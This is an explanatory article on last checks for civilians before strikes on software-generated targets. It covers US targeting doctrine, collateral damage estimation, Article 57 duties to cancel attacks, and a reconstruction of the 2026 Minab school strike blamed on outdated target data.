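# Last checks for civilians before a strike on a generated target

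## How a strike is approved and what a last check is for

A last check is a fresh look at the place a weapon is about to hit, to find out who is there now and whether the attack should still go ahead. It happens just before or just after release (the moment a crew launches or drops the weapon). Armed forces need this check because approval, the decision that they may lawfully attack a target within stated limits, usually comes earlier, by anything from minutes to years. In between, people may arrive, the targeted person may leave, or an office may become a clinic. Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

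Much of the current interest in last checks comes from generated targets, which are people or places that software flags for attack after sorting intelligence data, and that people then approve. Such software can lengthen a target list very quickly. Neither the software nor an analyst writing a list by hand can show who will be at the target an hour after the list goes out, and several of the best-known failures involved no AI.

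### From nomination to impact

The Pentagon has released much of its targeting rulebook, so the American sequence is the easiest for an outsider to follow. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual on targeting, describes a cycle of six phases, from a commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage.

An analyst on the staff of an air, land or naval command proposes a target, such as a house where an armed group stores rockets, with a file that gives its location, its function and why hitting it would help the campaign. A generated target enters the sequence at the same point, as a candidate, but software has done some or all of the sorting.

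Two checks follow, and their names are easy to mix up. The DoD Inspector General (2021), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, explained the difference in a review of targeting in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In vetting, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies assess whether the intelligence behind the file is accurate. This nominally takes ten days, and a commander may skip it. Validation is compulsory. Operations staff ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives, and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and how it may shoot). The check that every target must pass therefore mostly tests whether the thing described in the file may be attacked, and the check on whether the description is true is optional. Positive identification later tests some of the description too, but an out-of-date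 file can still pass through much of this process.

Once the target is on the list, planners match it to a weapon, choosing a warhead, a fuse, an aimpoint and perhaps a direction of approach. An analyst then makes a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast how many civilians that weapon would probably kill or injure at that place and time. The joint force commander approves a prioritised list, orders go out, and the crews plan their own part of the mission. Finally, the target engagement authority, the officer who can approve this particular strike, must confirm the identification before approving it. The crew then releases the weapon, which hits the house within seconds, though a long-range cruise missile can take an hour or more.

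Planned targets are supposed to be checked again after approval. During execution, they go through a shorter sequence that targeting staff call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in the 2018 manual that, for a planned target, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", and sometimes they lead to a change or a cancellation. Identification continues through the engagement in case something changes.

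A last check belongs at this point, but doctrine prescribes rather little for it. Staff who revalidate a target during execution are to ask whether it still contributes to the objectives, whether they have located it accurately, and how the attack will affect other friendly operations. A new check for civilians is covered only by a broader instruction to watch for any change in the surroundings that might affect the decision, which leaves a lot to the judgment of the people on shift.

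### Positive identification

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that the thing or person under attack is a lawful target. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, sets that degree at "reasonable certainty". Crews and analysts reach that certainty through sight, electronic emissions, friend-or-foe systems, or, when the target is a person, biometric data.

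The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the fullest public version of the American rules on estimating civilian harm, requires staff to identify a target while developing it and again before engaging it. If they cannot identify it, the estimate stops. A footnote supports this requirement with feedback from operations, which indicated that most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets, an error made before anyone considered blast and fragments.

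Positive identification concerns only the target. A crew can be right that a house holds rockets and not know that a family recently moved in upstairs.

### Targets that will not wait

Some targets, such as a launcher that has just fired or a commander in a car, are gone long before ten days of vetting could finish. For these, US forces use dynamic targeting, which normally deals with the current 24 hours. The steps are the same find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, but the crew does the work itself instead of confirming work done earlier. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a missile can complete the first five steps on its own, with much less coordination. Dynamic targeting often omits vetting but still includes validation.

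The collateral damage estimate is simpler too. Instead of a certified analyst in an operations centre, a controller on the ground, a forward observer or the aircrew makes a "field" estimate, usually as a spoken call. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that brings more risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain and do not normally allow the most refined weapon calculations. If the sensors lose the target, the crew will probably have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again.

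Strikes on fleeting targets and planned strikes both carry risks, for different reasons. A crew that attacks a fleeting target is usually watching it, so its information is seconds or minutes old, but very few people have checked what the crew thinks it sees. A planned target has a thick file that many people have read, but possibly nobody is watching the place.

### How analysts estimate collateral damage

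The method has five levels, and an analyst goes only as far as necessary. For each weapon or class of weapons, engineers publish a collateral effects radius, the distance within which it poses an unacceptable risk to civilians and their buildings. The radius combines the warhead's reach with an allowance for the weapon landing off its aimpoint. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and looks inside it for houses, schools, mosques, tents and other civilian objects. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. If there are any, the estimate is "high" for that level, and the analyst moves to the next, where the circle is generally smaller and the limits on the weapon are tighter.

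Level 1 uses a single large radius for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 narrows this to guided weapons as a class, and level 3 to a particular warhead and fuse. All three use the same risk standard: a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform should have less than a 10% chance of a serious fragment wound. At level 4, the bomb has to bury itself or explode inside the target building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst instead checks whether the blast would damage neighbouring buildings, with a limit of less than 1% structural damage.

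Only level 5 counts people. (A target that also serves a civilian purpose goes there regardless of distances.) For each affected building, the analyst calculates

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor.

The density comes from a regional table with rows for types of building, such as a village house, a school, a hospital or a restaurant, and columns for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1.0 for a building that reaches into the inner half of the circle and 0.25 for one that reaches only the outer half.

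Suppose, with invented figures, that the house next to the rocket store has two floors of 50 by 30 feet, or 3,000 square feet in total. Half of it lies inside the circle, partly in the inner half, so the multiplier is 1.0. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night, the estimate is 1.5 × 2 × 1.0 = 3 casualties by day and 1.5 × 6 × 1.0 = 9 at night. If the commander's threshold is five, the analyst marks the target "Day attack only". If both estimates had exceeded five, the target would have become "5 High", and the decision would have gone up to the secretary of defense or the president unless they had delegated it.

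The 2015 instruction calls that threshold the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. US doctrine dropped it in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces a conversation about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method. The method has had further editions, including one from July 2024 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite in the syllabus of the five-day course that qualifies analysts.

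### Transient civilians

The method does not count people who are passing through or visiting. In their 2015 text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list cars on the road and people walking down the street among the exclusions. The 2009 slides contain the same exclusion.

The method can miss visitors and passers-by. Level 5 multiplies floor area by usual occupancy, which leaves out dinner guests because they are not usual occupants and pedestrians because they are not in a building. Levels 1 to 4 look for objects inside a circle, so they take account of a person on the pavement only if the pavement belongs to a listed outdoor place, such as a park or a stadium. Level 4 also assumes that civilians are indoors, because nobody can accurately predict where transient people will be or how many. That reasoning is sound within limits, but it means that a "low" result at level 4 depends on the weapon's fragments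 staying underground and on nobody standing close to the hole it makes.

Analysts have to count crowds that intelligence can predict, such as the instruction's examples of rush-hour traffic, a soccer game and a parade. The count misses the few people whose presence can't be predicted, such as a cousin staying the night, a delivery driver, or children kicking a ball against a wall at the site.

One proposal quoted in Defense Daily would recalibrate the estimation process wherever it systematically underestimates casualties. That would help if the density table lists four people for a kind of house that usually holds seven, but it would not account for a cousin who is visiting that night. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs call collateral damage estimates "perishable" and warn staff never to present a level 5 figure as a precise casualty count.

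Pattern-of-life observation, which means watching a place or person over time to learn who comes and goes and when, gives a closer estimate than the table. Three days of drone video might show that nine people sleep in the house instead of the table's four, and that the children leave at half past seven. Commanders may replace the table's figures with such findings, but the refined estimate holds only while they maintain both the observation and the positive identification. If the drone leaves on Wednesday evening, there is no longer a basis for Thursday morning's estimate, even though the number in the file is unchanged.

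Watching longer is not enough on its own, because it shows what normally happens and the day of the strike may differ. Observers can also misread what they see through confirmation bias, the tendency to fit evidence to an existing belief. This happened in 2010, when a US drone crew followed a civilian convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for hours and mistook it for a hostile one.

### Three different questions

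Wes Bryant called in thousands of strikes for US special operations forces and later advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), he said that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start". After the first file, he said, the targeter has to corroborate them with other sources and examine both the target and the civilian presence as close to real time as possible.

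That advice involves three questions: whether the target is still there, who else is there, and whether the place still matches its description in the file. A look that answers one can leave the others open, and much confusion about whether a force "checked" comes from treating them as one question.

Facts about a target go out of date at different speeds. A building's use changes over weeks or months, so an analyst can check it the day before, with a recent image, local records and enough time to compare them. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, limited the age of imagery used in estimates to 90 days, or 180 where nothing suggested a change. Such a limit is a validity window, a period after which staff must check information again before relying on it. Having no such limit, or ignoring it, can be fatal,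 as in Minab, Iran, in 2026, where US forces struck a school on intelligence that was years out of date. Information about whether a particular commander is still in the house can go out of date in minutes or hours, and information about who is on the path outside can go out of date in seconds.

The purposes of a last check call for different kinds of observation. To confirm that a target is still there, a crew needs an unbroken track or a fresh identification. To learn who else is there, it needs a view of everyone at the site, including people indoors, whom an overhead camera will not show. A pilot who compares the live image with the one in the file will find that they match even if the building has become a school, because it is the same building. Somebody has to ask what the building is used for now, and a pilot with two minutes left before release is badly placed to do that.

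### How much a last look can buy

A small model helps with the question of who else is at the location. Its numbers are invented to show how the parts interact, and they don't measure how often real strikes go wrong.

Suppose that civilians are present at a target with probability 0.3 when a crew checks it. When civilians are there, the crew detects them 80% of the time, and it never reports civilians who are not there. Out of 100 planned strikes, 30 have civilians at the site. The crew finds them in 24 cases and calls off those attacks. The other 76 go ahead, including 6 with civilians at the site. After a check that finds no one, the chance that civilians are present is therefore 6 in 76, or about 8%, down from 30%.

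Now let time pass. Suppose that new people turn up at random, once an hour on average, and stay. The chance that nobody arrives within *t* hours is e^(−t), so the chance that someone is there at impact, after a clear look, is 1 − 0.92 × e^(−t). For five minutes this gives about 15%, and for an hour about 66%. A perfect look, one that never misses anybody, still leaves 8% at five minutes, and all of that comes from people who arrived after it. (The two figures of 8% match only because of the numbers chosen.)

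| Time from last look to impact | No look at all | Look that finds 80% | Perfect look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 45% | 28% | 22% |
| 60 minutes | 74% | 66% | 63% |

As the bottom row shows, an hour after the look, a crew that saw nobody is barely better informed than a crew that never looked, and a flawless sensor would hardly have changed that. With these numbers, the people the look missed and the people who came later contribute equally to the chance that someone is there at just under five minutes. At shorter intervals, improving the look helps more than shortening the wait, and at longer intervals the reverse is true.

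The wait includes the weapon's flight time. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already tell US analysts to allow for this time, and for the delay between clearance and launch, when a target is moving, since it may have driven up to a civilian building by the time the weapon lands. The same allowance is needed when the target is a house, because civilians may walk towards it during the wait.

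Real sites will differ from the model in both directions. People leave as well as arrive, which would lower the one-hour figures, while a busy street at noon gets a new arrival every few seconds. The model's assumption that misses are random is the most likely to mislead. Under that assumption, a second clear look straight after the first would cut the 8% to under 2%. But a family asleep under a concrete roof is invisible on both passes for the same reason, so a crew that looks twice through the same camera may become more confident without having learned anything.

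## Article 57(2)(b): the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol (1977) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains in its online casebook that without this last phrase, almost anything could count as a target because the enemy might use it one day. If an armed group moved its rockets out of a house last week and a family moved in, the house is a civilian object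 today, even if an old file still lists it as a target. Places such as hospitals, dams and important cultural sites have special protection, and an attacker may strike them only in narrow circumstances, even when the enemy misuses them.

The presence of civilians at a target does not by itself trigger the duty. The law accepts that attacks on lawful targets will sometimes kill bystanders, but it requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if the expected loss would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 contains no number, so the old US casualty cutoff does not determine whether a strike is lawful. A pilot who sees two people walk past a large ammunition depot may have no duty under this provision to turn back, although the pilot's orders may well be stricter.

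### The duties around it

Article 57 opens by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Jean-François Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in his own name, disagrees with the many lawyers who have treated this as a preamble. He points out that the rest of the article covers attacks, whereas constant care covers military operations, which include troop movements before any fighting. Because this duty applies more widely than the others, it must have some content of its own.

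Three duties then fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. And they must not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm. (The article also contains a duty to warn civilians where circumstances permit.)

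The duty to minimise harm has no threshold, so planners have to reduce expected harm if they feasibly can, even when it is nowhere near excessive. Often the easiest way is to pick a different hour. Quéguiner takes an example from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, in which the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries during the Second World War on days and at times when the workers were away. He adds that the Allies took no such care outside the occupied countries.

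The Protocol deals mainly with wars between states and binds only the states that joined it, which the United States did not. Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law, fills much of both gaps. Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, gives the rules from a large ICRC study published in 2005. Under Rule 19, each party to a conflict must "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" when the same facts become apparent. Henckaerts lists the rule as applying both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The US government has criticised the study's methods, so the list alone does not settle what binds American crews, but the Pentagon's own guidance includes some similar duties. In 2023 the Department of Defense updated its Law of War Manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are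 protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, while Rule 19 puts the duty on the party as a whole. Rule 19 also limits the duty to what is "feasible", a word the treaty sentence does not contain. That limit openly allows for the fact that a fired artillery shell cannot be recalled.

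### Does the duty include looking again?

Most of the disagreement that matters for last checks is over the words "becomes apparent". On a narrow reading, attackers only have to act on what they happen to learn. A crew must respond if it notices children in the yard, but it doesn't break this rule by never pointing a camera there. On a wide reading, attackers must look again before the attack wherever feasible.

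The wide reading needs more than the cancellation sentence to support it. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and to assess the likely harm to civilians.
2. This duty lasts until the attack, and does not end with approval.
3. Between approval and attack, the facts may change.
4. So the attacker must look again before the attack, wherever that is feasible.

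Facts change, and the treaty explicitly imposes a duty to verify. The main question is whether that duty lasts until the attack.

The argument against requiring a second search is based on the drafting. The phrase "do everything feasible to verify" appears in the paragraph about people who plan or decide on an attack. The sentence on cancellation uses "becomes apparent", which describes noticing something rather than searching for it. If the negotiators had wanted a second search, they could have repeated the earlier wording.

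Quéguiner accepts that the treaty places verification at the planning and deciding stage. But he writes in a footnote, citing the jurist Jorge Urbina, that if time passes before the attack, the attacker must update its information to check that the nature of the target has not changed. That duty would cover a rocket store that has become a home, but it would not clearly cover a cousin who has come to stay in a house that still holds rockets, because the cousin's arrival does not change the nature of the target.

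In the cousin's case, the wide reading has to rely on the duty of constant care or on customary law. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, was one of them. They took "constant" to mean a continuing duty to stay aware of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. They were writing about cyberattacks and speak for no government, but they were interpreting the same word. Their example gives the wide reading less support. An operator who is already monitoring the target network must report any material change to the commander, but the example does not settle whether anyone had to be monitoring it in the first place.

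Customary law is a firmer basis for a duty to keep checking after a strike is approved. Rules 16 and 18 of Henckaerts's list require "each party to the conflict" to do everything feasible to verify targets and to assess whether the expected harm would be excessive. Neither rule mentions planners, and both bind the party as a whole, so these duties continue after an officer has signed the approval.

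The rule's purpose is also an argument against the narrow reading. If the duty arises only from knowledge gained by accident, a force that switches off its cameras after approval has fewer duties than one that keeps watching, which is a strange result for a rule meant to spare civilians. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that deliberately avoiding knowledge already breaches good faith. That is right, but it doesn't cover a force that honestly never thought to look.

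Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, takes the wide view but gives little argument for it. It writes that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and should confirm information about civilians before every attack. This goes further than the law, which requires only what is feasible. With that limit added, the wide reading is stronger, at least for planned strikes where hours or days separate approval from release. How much it requires in practice depends on what "feasible" means.

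### What is feasible, and for whom

Lawyers usually read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's casebook lists considerations that can affect the answer:

- how important and urgent the target is;
- the range, accuracy and effects of the available weapons;
- how close civilians are;
- the risk to the attacker's own forces;
- the alternatives;
- the need to save certain weapons for later targets.

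In some cases, it is fairly clear whether to make a last check. If a store of rockets will still be there tomorrow and a drone is already circling above it, a second look has almost no drawback. If a launcher is about to fire and the only aircraft nearby would have to fly past air defences for a better view, a second look may endanger the aircraft and give the launcher time to fire.

The standard depends on the means available to a force. Quéguiner interprets the duty to verify as requiring every force to make systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available to it, but not to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. Similarly, he concludes that states need not buy precision weapons, but must use them if they have them and can practically do so.

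Some scholars object that this holds rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones, when the law of war is supposed to treat both sides equally. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the conduct of hostilities, called such claims an "inadmissible discriminatory bias". Quéguiner, drawing on the American scholar Michael Schmitt, answers that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that excusing an army from care it could take because its enemy could not would defeat their purpose. Another objection is that a duty to use the best equipment would discourage states from developing it. Quéguiner finds that unconvincing because armies want precise weapons mainly for military reasons, and the same is surely true of drones, which armies bought to find enemies.

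A drone that can watch for hours makes more precautions feasible for a force that has one over the target or could send one without giving up something more important. Nathalie Weizmann, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, a chapter that gives her personal views, writes that real-time drone surveillance may widen the range of precautions available before an attack. She cautions that altitude and distance degrade the picture, crews can mistake ordinary activity for military activity, and an operator can process only so much conflicting data at once. A long watch makes it hard to argue that nobody could have looked again, but the crew may still misunderstand what it sees.

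The case is harder when the attacker's own pace has created the shortage of drones. Suppose software helps a force approve 200 fixed targets in a day, but the force has only enough drones to recheck 20. Among the other 180, a last look was perhaps infeasible for any truly urgent target. For a warehouse that has stood in the same place for a year, the shortage is a reason to wait until a drone is free. Wanting to keep up the tempo is not on the casebook's list, although a military lawyer could try to argue that it counts as urgency.

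Quéguiner also accepts that a force may analyze sudden targets faster, using criteria it has set in advance, provided the analysis still leaves room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding that in Iraq in 2003 the American process for estimating civilian harm worked fairly well for targets planned in advance. For targets that emerged suddenly, crews lacked the time for precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

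Courts and investigators have to judge an attack by what the attacker knew or should have found out beforehand, not by how many people died. The ICRC's casebook notes that this makes violations very hard to prove, since the evidence lies in military plans that neither side has to publish. A force that never looked has an extra advantage, because it has no video showing what it missed. In its 2024 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC complains that some states now dispute the duty to take "all feasible" precautions, or treat it more as policy than as law.

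### Who has to stop the attack

The negotiators disagreed about which ranks the provision should cover. Jensen quotes the Swiss delegation, which worried that the phrase "those who plan or decide" might burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibility. Switzerland said it would read the provision as applying only to high commands. Delegations from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar points. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol acknowledged that the worry had some basis. But it recorded that a very large majority wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The commentary concluded that high commands must train such officers well enough to decide correctly.

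That debate concerned the duties of those who plan or decide on attacks. Article 57(2)(b) mentions no rank, and Quéguiner reads it as a "special and personal obligation" on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. In one of his examples, an aircrew has orders to bomb a command centre and sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must hold off, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, it may not attack, and its orders would not excuse an attack.

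Excessive harm is harder for a crew to judge. If planners want to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river, a pilot sent to one bridge cannot judge its military value, because that depends on all the others being destroyed too. Some scholars have concluded that only those who give the orders should face criminal responsibility for a disproportionate attack. Quéguiner replies with the example of a tank driver who is about to shell a bridge when he notices a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for the crowd. He has to pause so that the people can leave or his superiors can confirm the order given the new facts.

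This seems a sensible division of work. The driver does not need to know what the bridge is worth, because his superiors know that, but they do not know about the crowd. Because he can suspend the attack, both the bridge's value and the crowd can be considered before anyone fires.

Planners can also suspend or cancel an attack. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, aircraft repeatedly attacked vehicles that planners believed were military. The planners then began to doubt this, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They stopped the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. After reports that the convoy contained both military and civilian vehicles, NATO called off all further attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly at that point but should have had their doubts before the first bombs fell.

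In all these examples somebody sees something, but in 2018 Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, described a common situation, retold by Jensen, in which the person releasing the weapon sees nothing useful. Staff including a lawyer have reviewed and approved a target. An F-16 pilot receives a briefing and loads the target's details into the aircraft, but bad weather then hides the target. The pilot has to trust the briefing, the onboard computer that suggests when to release, and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot does not gather intelligence or do any legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control over such an attack is spread across many people, so studying the pilot alone gives a false picture of it.

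She is right about the practice, but it makes the duty to cancel fragile, because nothing can become apparent to this pilot. The duty can have an effect only if someone else can see the target, knows that watching it is their job, and can reach the pilot in time. Otherwise each person can reasonably believe that a colleague has looked. Quéguiner holds that everyone in the chain is liable for their own part, with intelligence staff answering for unreliable information and commanders for careless decisions. That helps after a strike, if an investigator can find who failed, but to prevent the strike a commander has to assign the last look to a particular person.

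### Whether a person must make the judgement

Jensen uses Ekelhof's pilot to support a larger claim, that Article 57 does not require human judgement. He argues that the article requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out. States have reached no consensus that the law requires human control: Germany and Greece support some degree of it, the United Kingdom has argued that direct human involvement in every detail may not be practical or desirable, and the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. Jensen sees no gap in responsibility, because the duties fall on commanders, designers and reviewers as well as on whoever fires the weapon. In his view, an autonomous weapon would therefore be lawful if it could apply the rules properly. He treats the duty to cancel as partly a requirement that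 the weapon be designed to stop an attack on evidence that it receives from outside or develops itself.

The ICRC rejects the starting point. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it wrote that the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make context-specific judgements, and that any AI system used in an attack must enable combatants to do so. The treaty's wording gives this some support, since "those who plan or decide" plainly meant people in 1977. Jensen could answer that commanders still plan and decide when they choose to send the weapon. But this answer is weakest on cancellation, because the decision to cancel comes after that choice and rests on facts the commander did not have.

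The ICRC's 2024 report warns that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will kill civilians faster and on a larger scale, and that without new legal limits autonomous weapons may take life-and-death decisions outside human control. Jensen's side might take the call for new limits as an admission that present law does not already forbid such weapons, but an organisation can believe that a duty exists and still want states to spell it out.

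The two sides may agree more about the last check than about anything else in Article 57. Deciding whether five deaths are excessive requires weighing them against a military advantage that can change from day to day, and Jensen himself accepted in 2020 that machines could not then match human judgement. Noticing that a person has walked into view is a much narrower task. A machine that paused and called an operator whenever that happened would not be judging proportionality, and pausing too often would not breach Article 57. The dispute matters even less for generated targets, because under either view the people who approve them have the duty to verify.

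### A family at the door

In a hypothetical case, an armed group keeps rockets in a house where nobody lives. A commander approved the target yesterday on an estimate of no civilian casualties. One minute before release, two adults and three children walk in, and nobody can tell from the video who the adults are. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so the expected number of civilian casualties rises from none to five.

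The house is still a military objective because the rockets are still there, and it has no special protection. Article 57(2)(b) therefore requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack only if five deaths would be excessive. The deaths would very likely be excessive if the house holds a few rusting rockets that nobody is preparing to fire. If the house supplies the daily bombardment of a town, a commander could reasonably conclude that the deaths would not be excessive, and the duty would not apply.

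Even so, the commander should probably not drop the bomb yet. The commander still has a separate duty to take feasible precautions to minimise harm. A store that has stood there for weeks will still be there when the family leaves, so waiting has little downside and the commander must wait. Delay is a serious danger only if a crew is about to fire those rockets at the town, and in that case the attack may lawfully go ahead with the family inside.

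The pilot may know none of this about the store. With a minute left, the pilot can hold fire, report the five people, and leave the proportionality judgment to someone who knows what the rockets are for.

Now assume that five deaths would be excessive, and vary who could see the door.

| Who could see the family | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot sees them | The pilot must stop | The pilot must stop |
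| A drone crew sees them but has no link to the pilot | The force knew, so it had to do everything feasible to pass the word | The same, and the force should have arranged a link beforehand if it could |
| A drone was free, but nobody sent it | No breach of the duty to cancel | Breach, because a second look was feasible |
| Thick cloud, and no other way to see | No breach | No breach |

The two readings give clearly different answers only when a drone was free and nobody sent it, which is the failure a commander can most easily prevent. Even the wide reading leaves this family exposed, because a force could look again by drone, see an empty house ten minutes before release, move the drone elsewhere and still kill all five. The law does not specify how close to release the last look must be. But if the drone could have stayed until release, it is hard to see how a look that ended ten minutes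 earlier was everything feasible.

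## Minab, 2026: a school struck on intelligence years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there, and the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly traced the strike to target data that nobody had updated.

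### The building and the morning

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which was a lawful target. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, CNN, 2026). The New York Times also found from imagery that the watchtowers had gone and that the school had gained three public entrances, a sports field on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

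The building may have become a school even before the fence went up. Visual investigators found that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families, but all were civilians, whatever their parents did. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) describes their last morning. News arrived that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the teachers started phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. One father fetched his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two small relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

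Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, collected accounts that put the first missile at about 11:16 to 11:20, though some other reports place it up to an hour earlier. A teacher in the yard with her preschoolers said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that part of the building. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three.

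The death tolls differ too, partly because different people counted different things.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported it | 168 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 168 children and 14 teachers | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

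The prosecutor's death toll, which replaced the official 168, includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has a name for each of the 157 deaths it counts and allows for a total as high as 168. The prosecutor and Airwars reached almost the same number by different methods, so a toll in the high 150s is the best supported.

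### What is official and what is reported

The Pentagon has published no findings. By June 2026 it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, according to Airwars. President Trump first blamed Iran, but the missile fragments that Iranian officials displayed after the strike were from a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might explain the strike, and that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

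Within two weeks of the strike, an unnamed US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). On 19 May the head of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said on the record that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). His command had apparently had a version of the report since April. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN article by Cohen from July, reports that commanders never ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant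 to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

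The explanation of the strike therefore depends on journalists and their mostly unnamed sources. Several outlets agree on the main points, which makes the explanation more credible, but they may have shared some sources.

### How the old label survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times. Central Command's staff then used that information to produce coordinates. The school building itself was on a US target list, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), so this was not a missile that strayed from the base next door.

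In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, in The Decoder, summarises an investigation by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times that explains why. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people who develop targets never learned of it.

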